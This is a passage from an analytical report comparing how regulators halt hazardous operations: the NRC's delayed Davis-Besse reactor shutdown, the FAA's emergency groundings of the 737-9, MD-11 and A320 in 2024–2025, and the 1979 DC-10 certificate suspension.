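| Estimated added risk of core damage | 1 in 18,500 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Level above which the guidance suggests refusal | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |

The estimate was more than five times the annual limit and ten times the limit for a temporary change. It was also about as large as the plant's entire core damage risk from all other causes. NRC officials told GAO that the risk was acceptable because it was temporary and the agency had allowed much higher risks at other plants. They also disputed that they had used the 1 in 200,000 figure, although the NRC gave it in its December 2002 written explanation of the decision.

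GAO's consultants, three professors of nuclear engineering, found that the estimate was too low because it ignored corrosion of the lid. The staff had considered cracks around the nozzles but not the lengthwise cracks through which acid could leak onto the steel. They also had not estimated their margin of error, which the consultants thought would have been wide enough to make the estimate's value questionable. Some staff relied heavily on the estimate, while one official ignored it. Another favoured the order because they thought the data on cracking were too thin to show that an ejection was improbable enough.

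FirstEnergy inspected the nozzles after the shutdown on 16 February and found five with cracks. While workers were repairing one of them, it tipped sideways, although the six inches of steel around it should have held it in place. Workers discovered the cavity on 5 March, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (September 2002). GAO gives the date as 7 March. The lining had held back the reactor's full pressure, which it was not designed to do, and had started to bulge.

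The NRC published a preliminary recalculation of the risk in September 2004 and the final version, *Davis-Besse Cracking of Control Rod Drive Mechanism Nozzles*, in January 2005. The analysts considered the range of damage that could have developed in the year before the discovery, and estimated the chance of a loss of cooling water during that year at 17 per cent for a small loss, 1.5 per cent for a medium one and 3 per cent for a large one. The added chance of core damage was 6 in 1,000, about 110 times the annual figure from 2001.

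The two figures are not directly comparable, because the new one also covered two defects that FirstEnergy identified later in 2002. Debris could have blocked the sump that supplied water to the emergency pumps, and it could have wrecked the high-pressure pumps. For damage to the lid alone, the added risk was above 1 in 10,000. The analysts also put the chance of a nozzle ejection at about 1 in 100 per year, half the 2001 estimate. The staff had been suitably cautious about nozzle ejection, but their overall risk estimate was wrong because it left out other hazards.

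### Waiting for proof

Under section 2.202, the NRC could issue an order because of a potentially hazardous condition, without proving that a nozzle was leaking. The adequate-evidence standard is low. Besides the cracks at all six similar reactors, the staff had FirstEnergy's own analysis, presented on 28 November, which estimated that one to nine nozzles were leaking. The licence allowed no such leaks, and a confirmed one would have required a shutdown within 30 hours.

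Many staff told the Inspector General that they were unwilling to act without absolute proof of a violation. GAO called this a Catch-22, because the NRC could get that proof only through an inspection, which required shutting down the reactor. In the draft order, however, the staff had argued that because FirstEnergy had not shown that its nozzles were sound, it should shut down the reactor until it did.

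The commissioners' assistants also questioned the deadline, asking why the reactor would be safe on 31 December and unsafe the next day. The staff had no technical answer, because they had chosen the date to give owners time to book inspectors. But any deadline for a slowly growing risk is arbitrary in this way. The staff could have replied that they lacked assurance that the reactor was safe on either day, and that the months up to 31 December were a concession to the owners.

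Officials also worried about a legal challenge. One said that litigation was a heavy burden and that the agency tried to make sure it would win. In this case there might have been no order to challenge. Shortly before the draft went to the commissioners, FirstEnergy's president had told the head of the reactor office that if the NRC's technical staff remained unconvinced, a phone call would be enough for the company to shut down before 31 December without an order.

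The NRC therefore had the power to stop the reactor, a finished order and a licensee that said it would comply. But an official still had to decide to use that power, and it is not clear that the official in charge ever meant to. The head of the reactor office had signed a memo calling operation beyond 31 December without the inspections "unacceptable". The same official later told the Inspector General that there had been no regulatory basis for the order and that the draft only put the commissioners on notice. Nobody else the Inspector General interviewed questioned the regulatory basis.

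The draft order was still somewhat useful as a threat. FirstEnergy had asked for 13 weeks beyond the deadline and settled for just under seven.

### The Inspector General and the chairman disagree

The Inspector General opened the inquiry after the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, complained about the NRC's oversight of the plant. In a report of 30 December 2002, the Inspector General concluded that a desire to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had largely driven the decision. One of the NRC's performance goals at the time was to reduce unnecessary regulatory burden. The head of the reactor office said the agency should consider the "business case" if it could still maintain safety. A staff official recalled considering how much money FirstEnergy would lose if it shut the plant down and found no cracks.

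The NRC's chairman replied nine days later, on behalf of a unanimous Commission, in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* (Meserve, 2003). He called the findings unfair and accepted only part of one, agreeing that the staff should have recorded their reasons sooner and made sure they understood what FirstEnergy was offering. He argued that safety had come first, because the staff agreed to the delay only after concluding unanimously that it posed no significant safety concern. The bulletin had always allowed owners to justify a later date. He also denied that the NRC required absolute proof. The agency would have needed proof of a leak to base the order on a violation, but the draft order was based on a lack of reasonable assurance.

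Meserve was right about the draft, but the Inspector General was describing how staff reasoned when deciding whether to issue it. GAO later also reported that staff believed they needed proof. It found nothing in the NRC's records to support or refute what the Inspector General said about cost. The NRC had no list of who attended the staff meeting, no record of the votes and no analysis from that time of FirstEnergy's measures. It explained the decision to FirstEnergy in writing a year later, after the cavity had become public.

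The Inspector General's account seems more plausible to the extent that little else changed between 21 and 29 November. The staff already knew about the cracks at other plants. The revised risk assessment and FirstEnergy's list of measures were new, but one NRC official dismissed the measures as "window dressing" because such a small drop in temperature would barely slow a crack in seven weeks. The staff gave more weight to the dedicated operator, then learned that FirstEnergy planned to assign the task to someone with other duties. Meserve replied that this misunderstanding had not affected the risk assessment.

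*Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, a critique by two campaign groups, the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, blamed the decision on a lack of nerve. GAO said it could not judge whether the decision was reasonable, because the NRC had no guidance for such decisions and had not properly recorded how it made this one. It recommended that the agency write guidance for shutdown decisions. The NRC disagreed, and officials defended the process as the one they used for about 1,500 licensing decisions a year. In a letter of 5 May 2004, the NRC also complained that GAO's draft was not balanced.

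Most of those 1,500 decisions presumably began with an owner asking permission to change something. But when officials consider a shutdown, the reactor is already running, and it keeps running if they can't agree.

### What FirstEnergy did not show the NRC

FirstEnergy based much of its case on its past inspections of the lid. In a presentation to an NRC commissioner on 27 April 2001, the company said that it had cleaned and inspected the lid during previous shutdowns and found no cracks or leaks. The NRC task force established that workers had only partly cleaned the lid during the previous three refuelling shutdowns. Thick deposits of boric acid remained near the centre and hid some nozzles from view.

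FirstEnergy had a video from April 2000 that showed red and brown deposits, a sign of rusting steel. Several managers and engineers watched it in late 2001 while preparing to meet the NRC, but the company gave the agency only still images, which showed nozzles free of significant deposits. In November, the company acknowledged that deposits masked some nozzles, but it did not disclose their amount or colour. The task force thought that with accurate information, the NRC might have found the damage a few months sooner.

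FirstEnergy's internal checks were no better. An April 2000 staff newsletter celebrated the first successful cleaning of the lid in the plant's history, and a quality audit also recorded the lid as clean.

The NRC had its own chances to find the problem. In 2000 its resident inspector saw a picture of rust and boric acid on the lid. Inspectors also knew that boric acid was clogging the filters of air monitors inside the reactor building. They did not realise what this might mean and did not fully report it to colleagues who might have. The agency considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less. None of the three headquarters managers who had handled Davis-Besse since 1999 had visited it by the time of the decision. At Peach Bottom the NRC could check a tip by putting people in the control room, but nobody could inspect this lid properly while the reactor was running,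 so the agency depended on FirstEnergy's records.

### Was the decision reasonable at the time?

Meserve's best argument was that the staff had judged the cracks correctly. The nozzles had 24 cracks. Only one ran around a nozzle, and it was just over an inch long and did not go all the way through. None of the cracks was likely to cause a nozzle to be ejected by February. Meserve considered it unfair to judge the staff by the corrosion, which they did not know about.

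This is fair to the people who voted on 28 November, several of whom had probably never heard of the danger, but it is a weaker defence of the agency. In 1993 the NRC reviewed the possibility that leaking nozzles would corrode a reactor lid, and accepted the industry's view that inspections would catch the damage in time. Tests had shown that steel could corrode by about four inches a year where boric acid leaked from a nozzle. Some people at the NRC knew of these results, but the task force found that most of the staff did not.

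The case for delay depended heavily on the risk estimate, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose shutting down on 31 December would have cost $10 million. At the original estimate of a 1 in 200,000 chance of core damage, the delay is worth it unless an accident would do more than $2 trillion of damage. Prorated to the seven weeks of delay, the recalculated risk is about 1 in 1,300, which lowers the threshold to $13 billion. The NRC says it considers costs only after it is satisfied about safety. Still, officials who believed the original estimate could sincerely regard an early shutdown as wasteful. They should have considered how wrong the estimate might be, as NRC guidance already called for.

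The decision was also wrong for a narrower reason that does not depend on hindsight. Nine of the 24 cracks went right through the nozzle wall and could leak. The licence prohibited such leaks, and in November the staff had already expected cracks of this kind.

If the nozzle had been leaking for six to eight years, as FirstEnergy first concluded, an order would not have prevented most of the damage. A December inspection would presumably have found a slightly smaller cavity and spared the public seven weeks of risk. But in February 2007 the NRC learned that Exponent, a consultant FirstEnergy had hired for a dispute with its insurer, had concluded that the cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks. FirstEnergy had an interest in a theory that made the damage look sudden. If the theory is right, though, a December inspection might have caught the leak before it did much harm.

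Either way, FirstEnergy's seven extra weeks of operation were a poor bargain. The plant did not get permission to restart until March 2004.

### The order against David Geisen

By May 2004 the NRC's investigators and the Department of Justice were both examining FirstEnergy's liability for what it had told the agency. They pursued the engineer David Geisen, among others. In January 2006 the NRC banned him for five years, accusing him of deliberately contributing to statements he knew were incomplete or inaccurate. It did not wait for a hearing, although it had had its investigation report for more than two years. *David Geisen's Motion to Compel the Production*, which requested an uncensored copy, indicates that the NRC had the report by 22 August 2003.

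A federal jury convicted Geisen of making false statements to the NRC, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2010. The jurors could convict if they found that Geisen either knew the statements were false or deliberately avoided finding out, and they did not have to say which. The NRC also brought its own case, under a rule on deliberate misconduct that covered only actual knowledge. Its licensing board therefore could not treat the conviction as proof that Geisen had broken the rule. The NRC staff had to prove knowledge separately, and the board ruled against them.

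The staff appealed, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission affirmed the board's decision in Geisen's favor in 2010, when he was already in the fifth and final year of his ban. The agency later proposed to extend its rule to people who deliberately avoid learning the truth. Commenters objected that the standard was too subjective to apply, and the agency dropped the proposal in 2015.

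## Emergency airworthiness directives in 2024 and 2025: the 737-9, the MD-11 and the Airbus A320

At Davis-Besse, many NRC staff wanted proof before they would stop a single reactor. By contrast, the FAA grounded more than a hundred Boeing 737-9s in January 2024, the day after one accident. In November 2025 it grounded a similar number of MD-11 freighters after a crash whose cause, it said, was still under investigation. Both times it used an airworthiness directive, a legally binding rule that requires owners of an aircraft type to correct an unsafe condition. In an emergency, the FAA sends the directive straight to operators. The directive binds them on receipt, and public comment comes later.

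### A rule about a design

Unlike an NRC order, which is directed at a company, an airworthiness directive applies to a model of aircraft. Each directive is legally a regulation and adds an entry to part 39 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The FAA's authority to issue them comes from 49 U.S.C. 44701, in which Congress told the agency to promote safe flight by making rules. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in 2019 under a separate emergency power, although it also issued directives on that aircraft in 2018 and 2020.

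To issue a directive after an accident, the FAA has to determine that other aircraft of the same design are likely to have the same unsafe condition or develop it. This test suits aircraft built in numbers to one design, because a defect in one is some evidence about the rest. The FAA doesn't have to show that any particular aircraft is defective or that its owner broke a rule. Because the FAA isn't accusing any owner, owners don't get individual hearings. The directive also leaves in place the type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of the design and the basis for approving each aircraft. Suspending that certificate is a more drastic step, which the FAA took against the DC-10 in 1979.

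Before a new rule takes effect, a US agency must normally publish a proposal, invite comments, and wait at least 30 days after issuing the final version. Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act lets it skip these steps for "good cause", which includes cases where they would be impracticable or contrary to the public interest. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024) justifies doing so for the 737-9 in a few sentences: losing part of the fuselage in flight could injure people or bring the aircraft down, so there was no time for comments. The good-cause finding also excused the FAA from analysing how the rule would affect small businesses.

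Most regulations bind people once they appear in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. Anyone who receives the text before then is bound sooner, so the FAA sends an emergency directive to every US owner and operator it knows of. The FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2024-02-51* (2024), the 737-9 order, was issued on 6 January and was "effective upon receipt". The agency published it in the Federal Register on 18 January to bind anyone who had not received it.

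The public then had 45 days to comment, until early March. By then nearly every affected aircraft had been flying again for a month, so comments were a weak check on the grounding. An owner who wants a faster way to challenge a directive can ask a federal appeals court to review it, but must obey it in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

The alternative method of compliance provides more useful flexibility. If an owner proposes a different way to deal with the hazard, an FAA manager can approve it without rewriting the directive. For some repairs, FAA-authorised engineers at Boeing can give the approval themselves. The FAA can also permit special flights, for example to move an aircraft to a repair base. It allowed these for the 737-9 as long as the cabin was unpressurised, because cabin pressure could push the part out. For the MD-11, it required individual approval for each special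 flight.

Whether a directive grounds a fleet depends largely on what owners must do before flying again. The FAA banned the 737-9 and the MD-11 from flying until the owner had inspected each aircraft, and repaired it if necessary, by a method the FAA had approved. The FAA had not yet approved a method when it issued either directive, so no owner could comply and every aircraft stayed on the ground. The A320 directive also required work before flight, but airlines already had the replacement software and could install it within hours.

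### The 737-9 door plug

The 737-9, one of the longer versions of the 737 MAX, needs an extra pair of exit doors towards the back of the cabin if it has many seats. On other 737-9s, a panel called a plug, about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high, fills each opening. On 5 January 2024, the left plug came off an Alaska Airlines 737-9 at nearly 15,000 feet, six minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries, and the pilots landed about 14 minutes later.

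The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines, puts the door plug's separation at about 5:13 p.m. in its final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025). Alaska grounded its own 737-9s immediately. The FAA's directive is dated the next day, at most about 28 hours after the separation. The agency's administrator later described the timing as "within hours".

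The FAA knew which part had failed but not why. Investigators had the aircraft, but never found the four bolts that should have stopped the plug from moving upwards. Boeing had the factory records. The NTSB eventually established that Boeing workers had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets, and that someone had closed it without the bolts. Nobody had made the required record of the removal, so nobody inspected the plug afterwards. Boeing's instructions for removing parts had caused compliance problems for at least ten years, and the FAA had accepted corrective actions that did not work.

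Boeing had not warned airlines about the plugs in advance. It sent its first inspection instructions on 8 January, and the FAA approved them the same day. By 9 January, however, Boeing was revising them because of feedback, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). The agency then required trial inspections of 40 aircraft and reviewed the data. The FAA (2024) approved the final version on 24 January, after a board of safety experts had scrutinised it.

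The release conditions required airlines to inspect certain bolts, guide tracks and fittings, examine both plugs and dozens of related parts, retighten fasteners and repair any damage. Airlines also had to report the results to Boeing under the FAA's *Approval of a Method of Compliance (MOC) to Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2024-02-51*. The FAA had estimated on the first day that an inspection would take four to eight hours per aircraft, but it took 18 days to settle what the inspection should include.

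By 31 January, airlines had inspected all but four of the 171 affected aircraft. Every plug they inspected had its bolts installed. The FAA had determined that the unsafe condition was likely to exist in other aircraft, but apparently no others were missing bolts.

The order was still reasonable, because nobody could know the bolts were there without looking, and the accident flight had 177 people on board.

 

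The length of the grounding is harder to judge. The FAA wanted data before it trusted Boeing's instructions, which makes sense for a factory error of unknown extent. But the 12 January version of those instructions would presumably have revealed a missing bolt, and the aircraft stayed grounded for twelve more days. Alaska alone had scheduled more than 5,000 flights with the 737-9 that month, according to Fortune (2024).

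The FAA's cost estimate includes none of this. It covers only inspection labour, at up to $680 per aircraft and $12,240 for all US operators. The total is also too low, because 144 US-registered aircraft at $680 each comes to $97,920.

The consequences for Boeing lasted much longer than the grounding. In January 2024 the FAA refused to let Boeing expand 737 MAX production. The limit, initially 38 aircraft a month, was still in force in July 2026, at 47 a month (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

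### The MD-11 after Louisville

On 4 November 2025, the left engine of a UPS MD-11 came off during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky, along with the pylon that attached it to the wing. The plane crashed, killing the three pilots and 12 people on the ground.

The FAA issued directive 2025-23-51 on 8 November, roughly 100 hours later. By then UPS had grounded its MD-11s, as AVweb's *FAA Grounds the MD-11* notes, and Boeing had recommended that other operators do the same. Broderick's *MD-11 Fleet Grounded While UPS Probe Continues* points out that the grounding gave investigators time to identify plausible causes without risking a second crash.

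In the published version, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), the FAA counted 109 US-registered aircraft and acknowledged that the cause was still under investigation. It argued that an engine had fallen off one aircraft and that the others had the same design. This was weaker evidence than the NRC had about Davis-Besse, when all six similar reactors had cracked nozzles. The obvious difference is that the FAA was acting just after an accident that killed fifteen people.

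Six days later the FAA replaced the order with directive 2025-23-53, which added the DC-10 and the MD-10, a modernised DC-10. The FAA added them because their engine and pylon structure is similar in design to the MD-11's, not because of a new accident. This raised the number of US-registered aircraft covered to 167.

Much of the relevant evidence had been in the industry's files for years before the MD-11 crash. AVweb's *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations* reports that in January 2026 the NTSB described fatigue cracks in a bearing in the pylon's rear mount. Transport Topics' *FAA Ends MD-11 Grounding After Boeing Review* reports that Boeing had warned operators about the part in 2011. FedEx and other operators had reported at least ten earlier failures of these bearings or the parts that held them in place.

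According to Newsday's *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew* (2026), Boeing told operators that a failed bearing would not endanger a flight. It added a better inspection procedure to the maintenance manual but never to the FAA-approved maintenance schedule, and UPS did not adopt it. After receiving seven of those reports, Boeing persuaded the FAA to lengthen the interval between major inspections from 19,900 flights to 29,260, and the aircraft that crashed had made 21,043 flights.

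On the old schedule, mechanics would have inspected it about 1,100 flights before the crash. They might still have missed the problem, because UPS required a check only for corrosion, according to the maintenance company. At hearings in May 2026, Boeing and FAA officials acknowledged that they had misunderstood the risk.

The MD-11 grounding lasted six months. In April 2026, McGarvey (2026), a congressman from Louisville, urged the FAA to make it permanent. The agency instead approved Boeing's procedure for returning the aircraft to service, which required airlines to replace a structural part first, according to FreightWaves' *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service*. FedEx, which had 29 MD-11s, resumed commercial flights with them on 10 May 2026 and returned the fleet to service gradually.

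UPS retired all its MD-11s in January 2026, according to the news digest Particle.news' *FAA Clears MD-11s After Boeing Fix as FedEx Restarts Flights*. FedEx plans to retire its own by 2032 and has ordered 16 Boeing freighters, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026). Reports of the May release mention only the MD-11 and its freighter version, so it is unclear whether the few working DC-10s were cleared at the same time.

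### The A320 and its earlier software

The A320 case began with a much milder event on 30 October 2025, when an A320 briefly descended without any command from its pilots. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the descent within seconds. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* identifies the flight as a JetBlue service from Cancun to Newark.

Airbus reviewed the incident and suspected one of the elevator aileron computers, which help control the aircraft's pitch and roll. It concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt the computer's data. On 28 November it asked airlines to modify around 6,000 aircraft immediately, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*.

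The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which regulates Airbus's designs, made the request compulsory the same day with its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2025), number 2025-0268-E. Airlines had to make the change before an aircraft's first flight on 30 November. The FAA issued its own directive, 2025-24-51, also on 28 November.

The affected computers ran software standard L104, and airlines could go back to an earlier one, L103+. ch-aviation reported that this essentially reversed a recent update and took a few hours at most, so mechanics could do it between flights. Some older aircraft needed new hardware, presumably because their computers could not load software in place. Aircraft that already had a suitable computer kept flying.

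Airbus held nearly all the evidence, and it was preliminary. EASA described the computer fault only as a "possible contributing factor", in a statement quoted by AVweb's *EASA Issues Emergency Directive On A320 Aircraft*. That was probably enough to justify the directive, because if Airbus was wrong, most airlines would have lost only a few hours per aircraft and a recent software update.

### Why the MD-11 waited six months

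| | 737-9 | MD-11 | A320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from event to order | Up to 28 hours | About 100 hours | About 700 hours |
| Cause known at the time of the order | Failed part only | No | Suspected |
| Approved fix available | No | No | Yes |
| Time from order to release | 18 days | 6 months | Hours of work per aircraft |

An emergency order can be lifted sooner when the fault is known and a fix is ready. Airlines could fix the A320 in hours because they only had to restore software they had used before. Checking the 737-9's bolts was simple too, once the FAA and Boeing had agreed on the instructions. For the MD-11, investigators first had to find out why the engine had come off, and then Boeing had to develop a repair.

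Diagnosis accounts for only part of the MD-11's six-month grounding, however. The NTSB had reported the cracked bearing by January, but the aircraft did not return until May. The bearing sits deep inside the pylon, and mechanics have to remove the engine to inspect it properly. Commercial pressure may also have been weaker, since the MD-11 was an old freighter with few operators.

The A320 order was fast only when measured from when Airbus found the likely cause. About 6,000 aircraft had kept flying for the four weeks after the incident with a fault nobody had yet identified. The MD-11s were on the ground while the cause was unknown. This difference seems sensible, because the A320 incident involved a few seconds of descent and the MD-11 accident destroyed an aircraft. But it means that after a mild first incident, aircraft with a serious fault can stay in service while the maker investigates.

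In all three cases, an airline or the maker acted before the regulator did. The directives still mattered because a voluntary stop binds only those who agree to it, and they can end it whenever they like. Alaska quickly ended part of its own stop. On 6 January it cleared 18 of its 65 aircraft to fly because mechanics had recently inspected their plugs, according to a company statement reproduced by Flightradar24. The FAA's directive required an approved inspection method, which did not exist yet, so those aircraft had to stop again.

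### Registers, fault reports and foreign regulators

The FAA can send a directive within hours because it keeps a register of US civil aircraft with their owners and serial numbers. The register does not reliably show how many of those aircraft are in use. Adding the DC-10 and MD-10 to the MD-11 order brought in 58 more registered aircraft. Only seven DC-10s were active in the United States and another eleven aircraft were in storage, according to Travel Extra's *US FAA Expands Emergency Airworthiness Directive to DC-10s*.

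Model and part numbers let regulators limit an order to the aircraft that need it. The 737-9 directive covered only aircraft with a plug, which is probably why it affected 171 aircraft when 215 were in service worldwide. For the A320, EASA (2026) lists the part numbers of the faulty and acceptable computers, so an airline can check its records to see which aircraft may fly.

Maintenance records can also make an order unnecessary. The older 737-900ER has identical door plugs, but the FAA only advised its operators to inspect them. The NTSB later found that every 737-900ER in service had flown long enough that mechanics should already have opened and inspected its plugs at least once. For the 737-9, Boeing's removal record was missing. If the factory had reliably recorded every plug its workers opened, the FAA might have been able to ground only those aircraft.

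FAA rules also require manufacturers and airlines to report certain kinds of failure, but reporting was not enough in the case of the MD-11. Operators reported broken bearings, but Boeing judged them harmless and the FAA agreed to less frequent inspections. A regulator that receives fault reports still needs engineers who can recognise a dangerous fault and are prepared to question the manufacturer's assessment.

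The manufacturer still has influence after the order is issued. Boeing wrote the inspection instructions for both the 737-9 and the MD-11, and the FAA reviewed and approved them. The FAA has little choice but to rely on Boeing, because nobody else knows the designs as well. The agency rejected Boeing's first instructions for the 737-9, which suggests that its review was more than a formality, although it had approved them a day earlier.

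Aircraft cross borders, so a national order is not enough. The regulator that oversees an aircraft's design normally acts first, and others adopt its findings. EASA acts for all EU member states and several other countries, and the FAA based its A320 directive on EASA's. Neither agency had to repeat Airbus's investigation before acting.

Each regulator still decides when aircraft under its authority may fly again. When the FAA approved the 737-9 inspections in January 2024, it told Boeing that the FAA had no authority to approve them for another country's directive and that Boeing would have to ask that country's regulator.

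## The DC-10 grounding of 1979

On 6 June 1979 the FAA suspended the type certificate of the McDonnell Douglas DC-10, a three-engine wide-body jet, grounding all 138 that US airlines operated. One had crashed in Chicago twelve days earlier. In the days between, the FAA had issued three inspection directives, and a passenger group had persuaded a federal judge to order a grounding. The FAA also barred foreign DC-10s from US airspace, but an appeals court later ruled that ban unlawful.

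The FAA had held back once before with the same aircraft. In June 1972 a cargo door blew out of a DC-10 that had just left Detroit, and the pilots managed to land. *Tensions, Trials, and Tribulations*, by FAA historian Kraus (2023), recounts that the agency issued no directive and let McDonnell Douglas fix the doors through service bulletins. In March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost its door in the same way and crashed in France, killing 346 people. The plane had not yet received the latest modification.

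### Three directives in eight days

American Airlines Flight 191 took off from Chicago on 25 May 1979 with 271 people on board. As it left the runway, the left engine broke away with its pylon, the structure that attaches it to the wing. This cut hydraulic lines, and the left wing's slats retracted. Slats are panels on the wing's front edge that provide lift at low speed. The missing engine had also powered the stall warning, so the pilots did not know the wing was about to lose lift. The aircraft crashed 31 seconds after leaving the ground, killing everyone on board and two people below, according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1979).

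Two days later, investigators found a broken bolt from the pylon. On 28 May the FAA ordered airlines to inspect the pylons by midnight Pacific time. The inspections revealed more defects, so on 29 May it grounded the fleet until airlines had done a more thorough check, which they had to repeat every 100 hours in service or ten days. The airlines quickly complied and the aircraft resumed flying.

By 2 June the NTSB had connected a pattern of cracks to a maintenance shortcut. McDonnell Douglas recommended removing the engine first and then the pylon. American and Continental removed them together with a forklift, and a misalignment of a fraction of an inch when refitting them could crack the pylon. American had classed the change as minor, so it did not need the FAA's approval. Kraus writes that McDonnell Douglas had advised against the method, but Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* reported that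 a vice-president of American insisted the manufacturer's staff had watched it many times and never objected. On 4 June the FAA issued its third directive, which required airlines to reinspect aircraft whose pylons they had removed and refitted.

Each directive addressed the latest finding. This approach limits disruption if that finding is the whole problem, but in this case it repeatedly was not. A congressman complained of the FAA's "yo-yo-like actions". Langhorne Bond, the agency's head, replied that it had acted on the best information it had at each stage.

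### The judge and the cracks

The Airline Passengers Association, a company that sold flight insurance and memberships to air travellers, asked a federal court in Washington to ground the DC-10 until investigators had found the cause of the crash. One judge, probably George Hart, refused, saying the effect on travellers would be "absolutely tremendous". (Kraus names him as Hart in one passage and Aubrey Robinson in another, but Time describes two judges who disagreed.) The association tried again, and on 5 June Judge Robinson ordered the FAA to ground the aircraft that night. He reasoned that passengers could suffer irreparable damage, while "all the airlines lose is money".

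The FAA asked for a delay so it could argue that it had acted prudently. The night then went as follows, in Washington time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 June, 9:30 p.m. | Judge Robinson puts his order on hold until a hearing the next morning |
| About 11 p.m. | FAA officials learn of new cracks in American Airlines aircraft |
| 6 June, 2:20 a.m. | Bond decides to suspend the type certificate |
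| 5:45 a.m. | Bond issues the suspension |
| 6:48 a.m. | An FAA official hands it to McDonnell Douglas's president in Los Angeles |
| 9 a.m. | At the hearing, the FAA drops its request that the judge reconsider |

Kraus gives both 5:45 and 6:48 as the time of the grounding. *Time* reports that the company's president received the order at 3:48 a.m. in Los Angeles, which is 6:48 in Washington, so the order was probably signed at 5:45 and delivered at 6:48. The 2:20 time for the decision comes from Robb (1981), *British Caledonian Airways Limited, Petitioner, v. Langhorne Bond*, the appeals court's opinion on the foreign ban.

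The FAA grounded the DC-10 because of the cracks, not because of the judge's order, which was on hold when officials phoned Bond in London with the new evidence. According to Time, Bond heard about the cracks before the agency's lawyers reached him about the court. He said afterwards that the cracks had changed his view from a "high likelihood of no risk" to "a sufficient likelihood of risk".

Still, the lawsuit probably made the suspension easier. FAA staff had spent part of 5 June planning how to carry out the judge's order, so they had a head start when Bond decided to ground the fleet. The court also had a role in lifting the suspension. In July a New Zealand newspaper, the Press, reported in *DC 10 ban may be lifted today* that, according to the FAA's spokesman, flights could resume only after a 24-hour delay for Robinson to review the agency's findings.

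The new cracks alarmed the FAA because inspectors had already cleared both aircraft, and it seemed that nobody had used a forklift on them. Either the inspections had missed the cracks or the metal had cracked within days, and either way, there was little reason to trust another round of inspections. The agency later reviewed the maintenance reports and decided that a forklift had caused these cracks, so Bond had acted partly on a mistake. The order was still defensible, because the inspections had missed the damage and a United Airlines DC-10 had a cracked pylon that the forklift method apparently did not explain.

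### What suspending a type certificate does

The FAA grants a type certificate when it finds that a design is safe and meets the agency's standards. It then gives each aircraft its own airworthiness certificate if the aircraft conforms to that design and is in condition to fly. When Bond suspended the DC-10's type certificate, he also made the airworthiness certificate of every US-registered DC-10 ineffective, whether or not the airline flying it had done anything wrong.

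Bond grounded the DC-10 on modest evidence. In the order, which the NTSB reproduced, he stated that the FAA had "reason to believe" that the aircraft "may not" meet the requirements for a type certificate. He cited the cracks and early results from an audit of the original certification, which suggested that the pylon might not comply with the rules. This looks no stricter than the NRC's adequate-evidence standard, since the FAA claimed only that the design might be defective.

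An owner can get an aircraft flying again by complying with an inspection directive, but has no such remedy under a suspension. Bond's order was to last until the FAA found that the DC-10 met its certification criteria, so even an airline whose pylons had no defects had to wait while the manufacturer and the agency re-examined the design. A suspension also covers every version of the aircraft. McDonnell Douglas called the order "extreme and unwarranted" because the defects had appeared only in the short-range model, although the pylons on the long-range models were almost identical.

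This bluntness was useful while the FAA did not know which part of the design to worry about. Bond set up three teams to examine the aircraft's design, manufacture and maintenance. They found gaps in McDonnell Douglas's analysis of whether the pylon would hold if one part failed. They also found 31 aircraft whose pylons had loose, failed or missing fasteners, a factory problem unrelated to forklifts. A narrower order aimed at the forklift method would have left those aircraft flying.

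The FAA restored the certificate on 13 July, after 37 days. Its directives required airlines to inspect the pylons and the slat mechanism and modify the stall warning before flying the aircraft again, and then to check key pylon fittings every 100 hours in service. The FAA also declared that fitting an engine and pylon as one unit would make an aircraft unairworthy. Bond said that lifting the grounding was the hardest decision he had ever made, and that grounding the fleet was the second hardest.

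Time put the airlines' losses at an estimated $5 million a day. The FAA later fined American $500,000 and Continental $100,000 over the forklifts, and McDonnell Douglas $300,000 over its quality control. Together the fines equaled a little over four hours of those losses, so the grounding, like the Peach Bottom shutdown, cost far more than the fines.

McDonnell Douglas appealed to the NTSB on 15 June, arguing that the order lacked substantial evidence. An administrative law judge, William Fowler, opened a hearing on 2 July, but according to Kraus, the NTSB's members stopped it during the lunch break. Ten days later, Bloxham (1979) reported in *Blow to DC10 hopes* that Fowler had ruled he would lift the grounding within 48 hours unless the FAA appealed. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though Fowler may have resumed the case. An FAA lawyer said the aircraft would stay grounded under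 a separate order anyway. The FAA lifted the suspension before anyone had to settle the matter.

### Emergency action against a certificate today

Bond relied partly on section 609 of the Federal Aviation Act, now section 44709 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code. Under the current law, the FAA must normally tell a certificate holder its reasons and let the holder respond before suspending or revoking the certificate. The holder can then appeal to the NTSB, and the appeal puts the order on hold. In an emergency, the FAA can act without first hearing from the holder, and its order stays in force during the appeal.

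Until 2000, the FAA's statement that an emergency existed was enough to keep an order in force during an appeal. The NTSB had to decide the appeal within 60 days, but a pilot or small airline could go without income throughout. AVweb's *The "Hoover Dam"* describes how pilots' unions, airline associations and other aviation groups lobbied for a quicker review. Congress added one in section 44709(e).

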